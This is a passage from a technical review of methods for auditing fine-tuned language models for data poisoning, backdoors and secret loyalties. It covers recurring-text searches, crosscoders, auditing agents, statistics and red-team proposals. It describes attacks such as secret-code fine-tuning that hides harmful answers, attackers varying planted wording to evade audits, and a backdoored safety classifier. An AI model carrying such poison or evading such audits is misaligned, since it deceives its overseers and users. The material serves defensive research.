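Here $p_f$ and $p_o$ are the token probabilities from the fine-tuned and original models, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. $D$ is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and 0.69 when no token has a nonzero probability under both. If there are only two possible tokens and fine-tuning raises the probability of one from 10% to 50%, $D$ is about 0.10.

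The researchers tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The affected task was among the top three for 73 models, but came first for only 12. Other tasks ranked highly in clean models too, so a large difference alone isn't evidence of poisoning.

Comparing the models' internal activations worked worse, putting the affected task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models. When the researchers measured each change against the average change in clean fine-tuned models, the task was in the top three for all 108. But in three matched pairs of models, one such measure ranked the task first whether or not the examples were poisoned, so it was detecting a task the model had trained on, which is much easier than detecting poison.

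### Searching for text that keeps coming back

The second stage looks at what the models write. For each of the three tasks, it samples 90 responses from each model and collects every string of up to six words. It keeps a string only if it appears in at least three of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's. The score for the task is the coverage of the most common remaining string:

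$$S = \max_{c}\ \frac{\text{fine-tuned responses that contain } c}{\text{all fine-tuned responses}}$$

A response counts only if $c$ includes a meaningful word that is absent from both the prompt and the original model's responses. If $S$ reaches 0.60 on any of the three tasks, the audit reports the model as poisoned.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.60 because they call an attack successful when the planted text appears in at least 60% of responses. They used no clean models to set it, so they can't have tuned it to make false alarms look rare. But this choice makes part of the result automatic, because any new word that appears in 60% of the responses scores at least 0.60. Of the 38 successful attacks that planted a fixed word or sentence, 35 included such a word, and the second stage caught all 35 when the researchers gave it the right task.

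| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Affected task in the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Recurring text found, given the right task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Right task reported by the full audit | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

In a larger set of 30 clean models, the audit flagged one because "make sure" kept appearing in its summaries of dialogues. Thirty models are too few to tell whether the actual false positive rate is 1% or 15%.

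More than half of the Llama attacks failed by the researchers' definition, which explains much of the low detection rate. The full audit identified the right task for 45 of the 53 that succeeded. However, a company would probably care about a model that inserted a brand name into 40% of its answers, and the researchers' threshold would count that attack as a failure.

The first stage is also necessary to avoid false alarms. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks instead of just the shortlist, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and took about 31 times as much computing time. But the shortlist only helps if the affected task is among the candidates. When the researchers removed that task, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Attackers who know how the audit works can sometimes evade it by varying the planted wording, though in most of the tests this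 also weakened the attack.

### A word the original model already used

The audit missed an attack that made a model use the word "Birds" in 92% of its verses. The search had discarded the word because the original model also mentioned birds in some of its verses. The highest-scoring string was "hello", at 0.56.

The main problem with using the method on amplified tendencies is that the search will catch an amplified word only if the word started out very rare and ended up in most responses. A word that the original model uses in 1% of its responses has a 40% chance of being absent from all 90 samples, but one used in 5% has only a 1% chance.

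Going from 1% to 60% raises the log-odds by 5, compared with about 1 for the first rise in goblin mentions that OpenAI measured. This method is even less suited to detecting flattery, because flattery doesn't need any particular word.

Dropping the comparison with the original model's responses produces too many false positives. When the researchers did that, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models, given the right task, but it also flagged 96 of 430 tests on clean models. Comparing rates might work better. If the original model mentioned birds in 20 of 90 verses and the fine-tuned model did so in 83, sampling error couldn't explain the difference. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the frequency of many words, so the auditor would need clean fine-tuned models to learn how large a change is normal.

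### Features that grow stronger

A comparison of internal features can pick up a concept that grew stronger without being new. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, ran about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and fine-tuned models. They then trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder from the previous section. It learns one list of features for both models, but gives each feature two directions:

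$$a_o \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{(o)}, \qquad a_f \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{(f)}$$

Here $a_o$ and $a_f$ are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ fires, and the $d_j$ are that feature's directions in the two models.

To score a feature, MNEME leaves it out of the reconstruction and calculates how much of it has to go back in to give the best fit. For the fine-tuned model, that amount is

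$$\beta_j^{(f)} = \arg\min_\beta \left\| a_f - \hat a_{f,-j} - \beta\, d_j^{(f)} \right\|^2$$

where $\hat a_{f,-j}$ is the reconstruction without feature $j$. If the amount is larger than in the original model, the feature counts as amplified, and if it is smaller, the feature counts as suppressed. A language model then labels the features. Nobody needs the fine-tuning data, but the auditor does need access to both models' activations.

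Kassem and colleagues tried this on models with known side effects. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o guess the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | What MNEME had to find | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge about weapons (three models) | Academic subjects that got worse | 92% to 98% | Lower |
| Insecure code | Academic subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
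| Insecure code | Harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples of obedience | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives different figures for some of these tests, such as 50% for harmful behaviour after training on insecure code.)

The accuracy figures for harmful behaviour don't measure false alarms. In the insecure code test, MNEME's precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, was 100%, and its accuracy exactly equalled its true positive rate. That can only happen if every case in the test was a real side effect, so a method that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The scores for the ten obedience examples have the same pattern. None of the tests included a fine-tuned model without side effects.

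An auditor would have a harder job than the researchers, who checked the crosscoders' around 100,000 features against behaviours they already knew about. The researchers also ran both models on the same text instead of having each generate its own. A model could start writing about goblins far more often without its internal representation of goblins changing much, in which case MNEME might detect very little.

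### Describing the differences in plain language

Another option is to have a language model read both sets of answers and describe how they differ. The danger is that it will always come up with something. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, deal with this by testing each description on new answers:

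1. Sort a bank of prompts into groups by subject, and have both models answer them.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it for a hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. Show a second language model the hypothesis and an answer from prompts that the first one didn't see. Ask it to score, from 0 to 100, which model the answer fits better.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models better than chance would.

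With hundreds of hypotheses, some will pass by luck. The researchers control this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It sorts the $m$ hypotheses by their p-values (the chance of seeing so strong a result if the models didn't differ) and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

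With 135 hypotheses, if only one passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 100 pass, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.037. This is much less strict than requiring a 95% chance of no false alarms.

For the first test, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran the test four times for each persona, using only prompts about the other 35. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that described the right persona. A model probably shows a persona it was explicitly told to adopt more clearly than a slight tendency it picked up from training data.

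They then tried three real changes to models. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed for each bank of prompts.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

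One of the ten edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and after the edit the model often described entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard test based only on the model's "yes" or "no" answers to personality questions had shown almost no change.

The Harry Potter results depended heavily on the prompts. The personality statements revealed nothing, but when the researchers asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, it often left blanks or got basic facts wrong. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents, so all 200 for one model would cost about $18. The researchers warn that the method may miss rare failures and that a hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are wrong.

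Unlike a search for absent text, this method can detect a tendency the original model already had. Suppose a trait appears in a share $p_0$ of the original model's answers and $p_1$ of the fine-tuned model's, and the second language model looks only for that trait. The AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

If praise for bad poems rises from 20% to 65%, the AUROC is 0.73, about as high as the average for the model trained on another model's reasoning. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% gives 0.503, which would take a very large number of answers to distinguish from chance. The weakest hypotheses that passed had AUROCs between about 0.57 and 0.62, equivalent to a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. A 14-point rise means about three more answers showing the behavior among the 20 pairs, and the first language model would have to detect them before anyone could test the hypothesis.

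### An agent that reads the data and questions the models

An auditor can use the training data to decide which questions to ask. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. Claude could read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, write code and run a safety test of 330 harmful prompts. It could also adapt that test, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to every prompt. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

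In one audit, the dataset taught GPT models a secret code. The agent learned the code from three examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model replied in code with instructions. The fine-tuned model would have appeared much safer if asked in plain English.

The researchers audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs 20 times each. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent got right at three false positive rates.

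| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus an adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless when the agent hadn't seen the fine-tuning data. Even when the agent could read the data, questioning the models didn't help until it could also adapt the safety test to what it had read.

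The best detection rate, 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, is based on very little evidence about harmless jobs. There were only 100 harmless audits, so 1% means one false alarm, and the researchers chose the cutoff, a score of 9, using those same audits. At zero false positives, the detection rate with all tools falls to 6.2%. Having another agent review the reports from ten audits was more stable. This approach caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, using only the data and the ability to question the models.

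Some false alarms came from real but unintended harmful changes in a model's behavior. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers even from a harmless model, so giving the agent better tools can also lead to more false alarms.

The agent's success rate was lowest on subliminal learning, where the data consisted of numbers from a misaligned teacher. When it did raise an alarm, it had often mistaken the phrase "just the numbers" for part of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. Its instructions also covered only safety, so although it didn't need to know the exact behaviour in advance, it had no reason to give a high score to a dataset that made a model fond of owls.

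### Summaries that depend on the opening

Models that summarise documents tend to rely on the opening sentences. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports that poisoning strengthens this tendency, even when the attacker was trying to do something else, such as reverse the sentiment of summaries or insert toxic language. A stronger reliance on opening sentences after fine-tuning can therefore be a warning sign of poisoning.

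To expose the habit, they made small changes to the first three sentences of a document, such as swapping letters, replacing a word with a synonym or paraphrasing a sentence. They then checked how often the summaries left out the opening. If $E$ is the rate before the changes and $E'$ the rate afterwards, the sensitivity score is

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{E' - E}{E}$$

A model that goes from leaving out the opening 8% of the time to 32% scores 3, and one that goes from 8% to 76% scores 8.5.

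Across nine models and six datasets, clean models had an average score of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 10% of the data poisoned, the average was 8.2 for reversed sentiment and 8.7 for toxic language. With 50% poisoned, the averages were between 10.4 and 10.9. A threshold of 7.5 separated the clean models from the poisoned ones perfectly. That result depends partly on using a higher threshold than the paper's stated rule gives. The rule is the clean average plus two standard deviations, which is 6.0, and about 5% of clean scores were above that.

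It is also unclear whether the score measures reliance on the opening. When Thota and Nilizadeh changed sentences in the middle and at the end of documents instead, poisoned models still scored 8.2, so they may be more fragile to changes anywhere in a document. The score also divides by $E$, and a model that relies more on the opening should leave it out less often to begin with. This makes $E$ smaller and raises the score even if $E'$ stays the same.

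The threshold comes from a set of clean reference models, so the auditor doesn't need the original version of the suspect model. But without that comparison, the score can't show whether this model's tendency grew stronger. A model that was always unusually fragile would look the same as a poisoned one.

A simpler measurement in the same study does show amplification. Poisoned models copied more from the source document instead of rephrasing it, although none of the attacks were designed to encourage copying. Similarity between the summary and the source ranged from 0.59 to 0.71 for clean models and from 0.77 to 0.90 for poisoned ones.

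When the training data was available, the researchers used influence scores to select the top 20% of examples, then checked them for reversed sentiment, toxicity, false facts and demographic bias. At least 84% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and the checks caught at least 84% of all the poisoned examples. This is far better than most earlier results with influence scores, but the four checks matched the four attacks, so the defender knew what to look for. To repair a model, the researchers trained it to make the flagged examples less likely, which removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases. Retraining without those examples removed all of it and took 18 minutes instead of 14.

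### When there is no original model

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who has the suspect model's weights but no training data and no clean model for comparison. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The benchmark has roughly 800 models with backdoors, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each.

The researchers' most successful method was simply to insert each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A defender looking for a phrase of several words would have far too many combinations to try. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the real one, and instead found strings that work as general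 jailbreaks.

Hughes and colleagues' test counts how often a bad behaviour occurs, so the defender must first specify that behaviour. Methods that compare the fine-tuned model with the original don't require this, because the original provides the standard. Even a defender who specified the right behaviour couldn't use the test to detect amplification. If a model praises 65% of bad poems with or without any added token, there is no trigger to find, and the test can't show whether fine-tuning raised the rate from 20% or it was always 65%.

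### Guatemala and the bad poems

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to comment on poems, and the data has two side effects. The original model never mentioned Guatemala in its comments, but the fine-tuned one mentions it in 10% of them. The original praised 20% of bad poems, and the fine-tuned one praises 30%. Both rates have risen by 10 percentage points.

An auditor who collects comments on 90 bad poems from each model should expect roughly these counts:

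| | Original | Fine-tuned | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Guatemala | 0 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Praises the poem | 18 | 27 | 12% |

The first row would look suspicious to anyone who read the comments, and a search for new words would find it. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, even though the auditor already knows to count praise. If the auditor tested 1,000 behaviours, including these two, and limited the chance of any false alarm to 5%, they would need about 180 comments from each model for a good chance of detecting the mentions of Guatemala, and about 900 from each to detect the praise.

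Reading the comments more carefully wouldn't help much, because the original model might have written any of the 27 kind ones. Nothing in the text distinguishes the 18 or so that would have appeared anyway from the 9 that the training data added. By contrast, a single mention of Guatemala in a comment about a sonnet is odd enough to investigate.

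## How far a warning can be trusted

A company that gets a warning about its data has to decide whether to delete examples, pay for another training run or do nothing. Many warnings will be wrong, and an auditor can work out some of the reasons in advance with simple arithmetic.

### When most flags are wrong

The filter with a 5% false positive rate in the first section gave mostly false alarms, and one with a 1% rate can do the same. If 100 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned and the filter catches 90% of them, it flags 90 poisoned examples and 499 clean ones, so it is right about 15% of the time. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

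$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. When poison is rare, $f$ matters much more than $t$. Catching every poisoned example would raise the precision only to 17%, while cutting false positives to 0.1% would raise it to 64%.

The same calculation applies to whole datasets. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught 56% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If one dataset in 200 were poisoned, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct.

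Low precision is tolerable if someone can check a flag by reading the example. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 transcripts from each version of the training data by how concerning they were. An earlier online version of the paper reports that when 3.125% of the data was poisoned, three transcripts got the top score, of which one was poisoned and two were ordinary conversations with explicit content.

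Three flags are too few to estimate a rate, but one correct flag in three is about ten times better than picking at random. The poisoned transcript gave practical guidance on political violence, so a reader would have known at once that something was wrong. If an example leans only slightly towards flattery, a reader may still be unable to tell whether anything is wrong after reading it.

### Small shifts and long lists of traits

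An auditor who compares two models also has to decide how many responses to collect. To tell a rate of $p_0$ from a rate of $p_1$, the number needed from each model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ on how often they want to detect a real difference. At the usual 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), they are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling 2% from 4% then takes about 1,140 responses from each model, and telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

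An auditor who tests 1,000 traits can allow for the extra false alarms by dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 1,000 (the Bonferroni correction). This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.06, and the auditor then needs about 3,500 responses for each trait to tell 2% from 4%. With only 1,140, the chance of detecting a real doubling would fall from 80% to about 10%.

Tripling the sample is enough to test a thousand times as many traits only if the same 3,500 responses can serve for every trait. If each trait needs its own prompts, the auditor has to collect and judge 3.5 million responses from each model. The correction for testing many traits also assumes that the auditor chose the traits beforehand. An auditor who notices many mentions of owls in the responses and then decides to test for owls needs to run the test on new responses.

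### Comparing with a model trained on clean data

With enough responses, an auditor can be almost certain that a fine-tuned model differs from the original. But ordinary fine-tuning causes differences too, so the auditor also needs a third model, trained from the same original with the same settings on clean data meant to teach the same thing. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{suspect}} - p_{\text{original}} = (p_{\text{suspect}} - p_{\text{clean}}) + (p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

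The first part is the effect of whatever is different about the suspect data, and the second is the effect of ordinary fine-tuning for this purpose. Here are two invented cases, showing how often each model flatters its users:

| Purpose | Original | Trained on clean data | Trained on suspect data | Change from original | Effect of suspect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly support assistant | 20% | 32% | 35% | +15 points | +3 points |
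| Terse legal assistant | 20% | 8% | 20% | 0 | +12 points |

An auditor who compared only with the original would flag the support assistant and pass the legal one, although the legal assistant's data encouraged flattery much more.

Wang and colleagues' New York data was a real case like the legal assistant's, because its push towards the city appeared only in comparison with a model trained on normal data.

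Lamerton and Roger compared their trained models with the originals and got confusing results. The earlier write-up reports that the trained models usually looked more benign in automated audits. When the auditing tool was given both the politician and the circumstances to test, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. The training data included many refusals, to stop the models from encouraging violence in the wrong circumstances. A control trained on the same refusals without the poison would have shown how much each part of the data contributed.

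Controls also show how often an audit raises a false alarm. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) questioned models directly and used a judge model to assess whether "something is off" in the answers. The judge flagged every evaluation of a model with a planted political preference, but also 30% of the evaluations of an unpoisoned control.

Clean data is hard to get. Another batch from the same supplier may have the same bias, and then both models will show it and the difference between them will disappear. A different supplier's data will also differ in other ways. Training controls on several independent datasets helps, because it shows how much the trait normally varies. The original model is still needed to tell amplification from implantation, because a model trained on clean data can't show what the tendency was before fine-tuning.

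### What PoisonForge tests

*PoisonForge*, a benchmark from May 2026, is a good source of evidence on what makes poisoning succeed, but its baselines are incomplete. It covers task-level poisoning, which affects a single task and needs no trigger, like the Guatemala attack in the previous section. The three target tasks are writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts and a longer story from a short summary. Each training set has 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 other tasks.

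The team fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and varied four features of the poison. These are the average attack success rates on the poem task:

| Feature | Options | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Years, birds, Central American countries, male pop singers | Years were easiest to plant and singers hardest |
| Form | One fixed word or name, or anything from the category | Years: 64.5% fixed, 77.9% category. Singers: 50.4% fixed, 12.7% category |
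| Mentions in each poisoned example | One or five | 26.0% with one and 57.7% with five, for fixed content |
| Length of response | About 100, 500 or 1,000 words | 33.7%, 26.0% and 11.4%, for fixed content with one mention |

(The figures for content and form are for five mentions, and all but the last row are for medium-length responses.)

Every model but one exceeded 70% in its most vulnerable configuration, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The average rate across all the medium-length configurations was 38.8% for poems, but 22.0% and 12.3% for the two story tasks. Model size made no significant difference. The planted content appeared in about 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, so routine testing would probably miss the attack.

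When the poisoned data contained several examples of a category, the trained models often produced other members of that category too. The poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the models trained on them used 39 on average, 82% of which were not in the poems. An auditor who searched the poems for one recurring year could therefore miss that they train models to mention years.

In a test on three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the parameters were trained. The team thinks full training dilutes the poison. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain part of the gap, as Feng and colleagues argued about subliminal learning. Calculating the loss on the prompts as well as the responses is an easy precaution, and it cut the success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

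### Predicting which attacks will work

The team also tried to predict whether an attack's success rate would be low (under 20%), medium or high (over 50%) from the four features and the model's size. On the poem task, the predictions were right 71% of the time for models left out of the predictor's training. On the story tasks, the same predictor was right only 48% and 38% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% and 83% after the team added the length of the task's input as a feature.

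The paper attributes the whole improvement to the new feature, but the team also changed the training data. The first predictor learned only from poems, while the second learned from two tasks and then predicted the third. With only three tasks, input length has just three values, so it mostly identifies the task. The 83% comes from the task with an average success rate of 12.3%, where always answering "low" would probably also do well.

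The team reports a correlation of −0.80 between input length and attack success across four tasks. With only four tasks, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Open-ended tasks are still plausibly easier to poison, and an auditor with limited time could reasonably start with them. The predictor itself is less useful to an auditor, because using it requires knowing what the attacker planted.

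### Does PoisonForge amplify anything?

Some of the paper's cases probably amplify an existing tendency, but the paper can't confirm this because it doesn't report how often the original models mentioned the planted content on the target tasks. They never mentioned it on other tasks. A model asked for a poem about Sunday morning would hardly ever bring up Guatemala or Michael Jackson, so training it to do so is almost certainly implantation. But birds are common in poetry, and *Localize-and-Detect* found that its original model already put them in some verses.

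Without the original models' rates, the attack results are also harder to interpret. The attack success rate counts every poem that contains the target word, including poems that would have contained it anyway. If the original model mentioned birds in 15% of its poems, a measured rate of 60% would mean a rise of 45 points. *PoisonForge* reports that attacks tended to work better with words that are more common in web text. Common words may be easier to amplify, but they would also score higher if the poison did nothing. Sampling the original models on the target tasks would show which cases are amplification.

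### Retraining to confirm a warning

The most direct way to test a warning is to remove the flagged examples and train again. Suppose a model trained on clean data praises 20% of bad poems, the model trained on the suspect data praises 35%, and a filter has flagged 500 examples. The auditor should train three kinds of model:

1. One on all the suspect data.
2. One without the 500 flagged examples.
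3. One without 500 randomly chosen examples on similar topics and of similar length.

The random removal shows what losing 500 examples does in itself. All three should train for the same number of steps, and the test prompts should be different from any used to choose the flagged examples. The auditor should also repeat each kind with several seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the examples. If the model trained on everything still praises 35%, the other two could give results like these:

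| Without flagged examples | Without random examples | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 35% | The flagged examples caused most of the rise |
| 28% | 35% | They caused part of it |
| 28% | 28% | Training on less data weakened the trait, and the flags were no better than chance |
| 35% | 35% | The flags were wrong, or the remaining data carry the same signal |
| 41% | 35% | The flagged examples were holding the trait down |

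The fourth row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose 1,000 examples encourage praise, and any 250 of them are enough to produce nearly the whole rise. If a filter correctly flags 700, the remaining 300 are still enough, so retraining without the flagged examples would change almost nothing even though every flag was right.

An auditor can investigate further by training one model on clean data plus the 500 flagged examples, and another on clean data plus 500 random examples from the suspect dataset. If only the flagged examples raise the rate, they can cause the trait, and the earlier null result probably means that similar examples remain. If both sets raise it equally, the signal is spread throughout the dataset, and the next step is to retrain without that whole source.

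If neither set raises it, the warning may have been false, or 500 examples may be too few. The clean data should be plentiful and in the same format, because Clarke and colleagues found that some poison works only when mixed with such data.

Rewriting the flagged examples is a less reliable way to find the cause than deleting them. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting often changed behaviour when deletion didn't, but training on responses rewritten to be critical could reduce a model's praise even if the flagged examples hadn't increased it. Corrections during training, such as reward shaping, have the same drawback.

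### How many training runs?

A difference between two single runs can easily be due to chance. *PoisonForge* repeated some tests with three random samples of the data. In one configuration, the success rate averaged 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If two sets of three runs varied that much, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 13 points, so even a fall from 35% to 21% could be noise. Runs on a fixed dataset may vary less, because these samples also changed the poisoned examples.

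If the standard deviation is 3 points and the auditor trains five models of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.9 points. A fall of 14 points would then be unmistakable, but a fall of 3 points could be due to chance. The auditor would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. More responses from each model can't replace the extra runs, because they don't show how much results vary from one training run to another.

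Each LoRA run in *PoisonForge* took about half an hour on one GPU, so 51 runs would take around 26 GPU-hours. That is practical for a small model, but an auditor of a large one may be limited to a few runs, which will confirm only large effects.

### Forethought's research proposals

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes improving filters and audits by attacking them. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the proposals as a rough note. The note focuses on attacks that create secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group. Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research.

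In the proposed experiments, one team poisons a model and another tries to catch it. The attackers win if the model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. The work would proceed in rounds:

1. The defenders set up the best available data filters and model audits, then stop changing them.
2. The attackers try to get poison past them. If they fail, they get more help, such as the chance to practise against the defences or to examine the model partway through training.
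3. Once an attack works, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders look for a response.
4. If the defenders can't find one, they get extra powers, such as keeping their filtering method secret. The aim is to find the smallest addition that lets them win reliably.

How much the defenders can do depends on the company's security. Forethought suggests dividing additional research effort between three situations:

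| The company's precautions | Share of effort | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Audits models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | 40% | Likely to be in place by the time the danger is greatest, and the risk is lower |
| Audits models and prevents swaps, but keeps no such records | 55% | More likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and the risk is higher |
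| Only audits models | 5% | An attacker could swap the model, which better audits of the original wouldn't prevent |

Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are now in the last of these situations. It expects that audits without reliable data records will eventually be insufficient, so one reason to study them is to forecast when they will fail. It also asks whether defenders can remove an unknown password from a model by planting and removing known ones, and whether an attacker who knows the audits can reliably evade them.

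The version of *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* on the forum LessWrong adds in a footnote that avoiding false positives is important because most training runs will not be poisoned. The experiments should therefore include clean models, since otherwise the defenders could win by flagging every model. A test for amplification would also need a different goal for the attackers, such as raising a trait a set amount above its rate in models trained on clean data without setting off an alarm.

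### Screening, records and access control

Later studies differ on how much data screening can achieve. Lamerton and Roger give the most encouraging evidence. Screening their training data turned up poisoned examples. Five simple ways of questioning their models, such as asking about hidden loyalties, never exposed a model's loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. But the poisoned examples were blatant, and according to the earlier write-up, subtler data could evade screening entirely.

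Draganov and colleagues found that poison could survive all 11 of the data-level defences they tested, and they recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on whole datasets and audits of trained models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from May 2026, also concludes that inspecting content isn't enough. It recommends that AI companies treat the training pipeline as a security problem and, by default, trust nobody with access to it, including executives. It warns that an attacker inside the pipeline could compromise the monitoring model, and cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor in a safety classifier with just 32 poisoned examples.

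*AI Integrity*, a June 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends using poison filters and auditable records of training data together with access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to deal with insider threats. Filters are still useful in this approach because they are cheap and can catch crude attacks.

Access controls and records work better against sabotage than against accidents. OpenAI's own reward encouraged the goblin references, so a tamper-proof log would have recorded them without preventing them. Good records would still help after a warning of either kind. If the auditor knows which supplier, model or reward produced each example, they can retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different source each time. This doesn't depend on a filter finding every bad example, and it is more likely to remove a signal that thousands of examples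 share.
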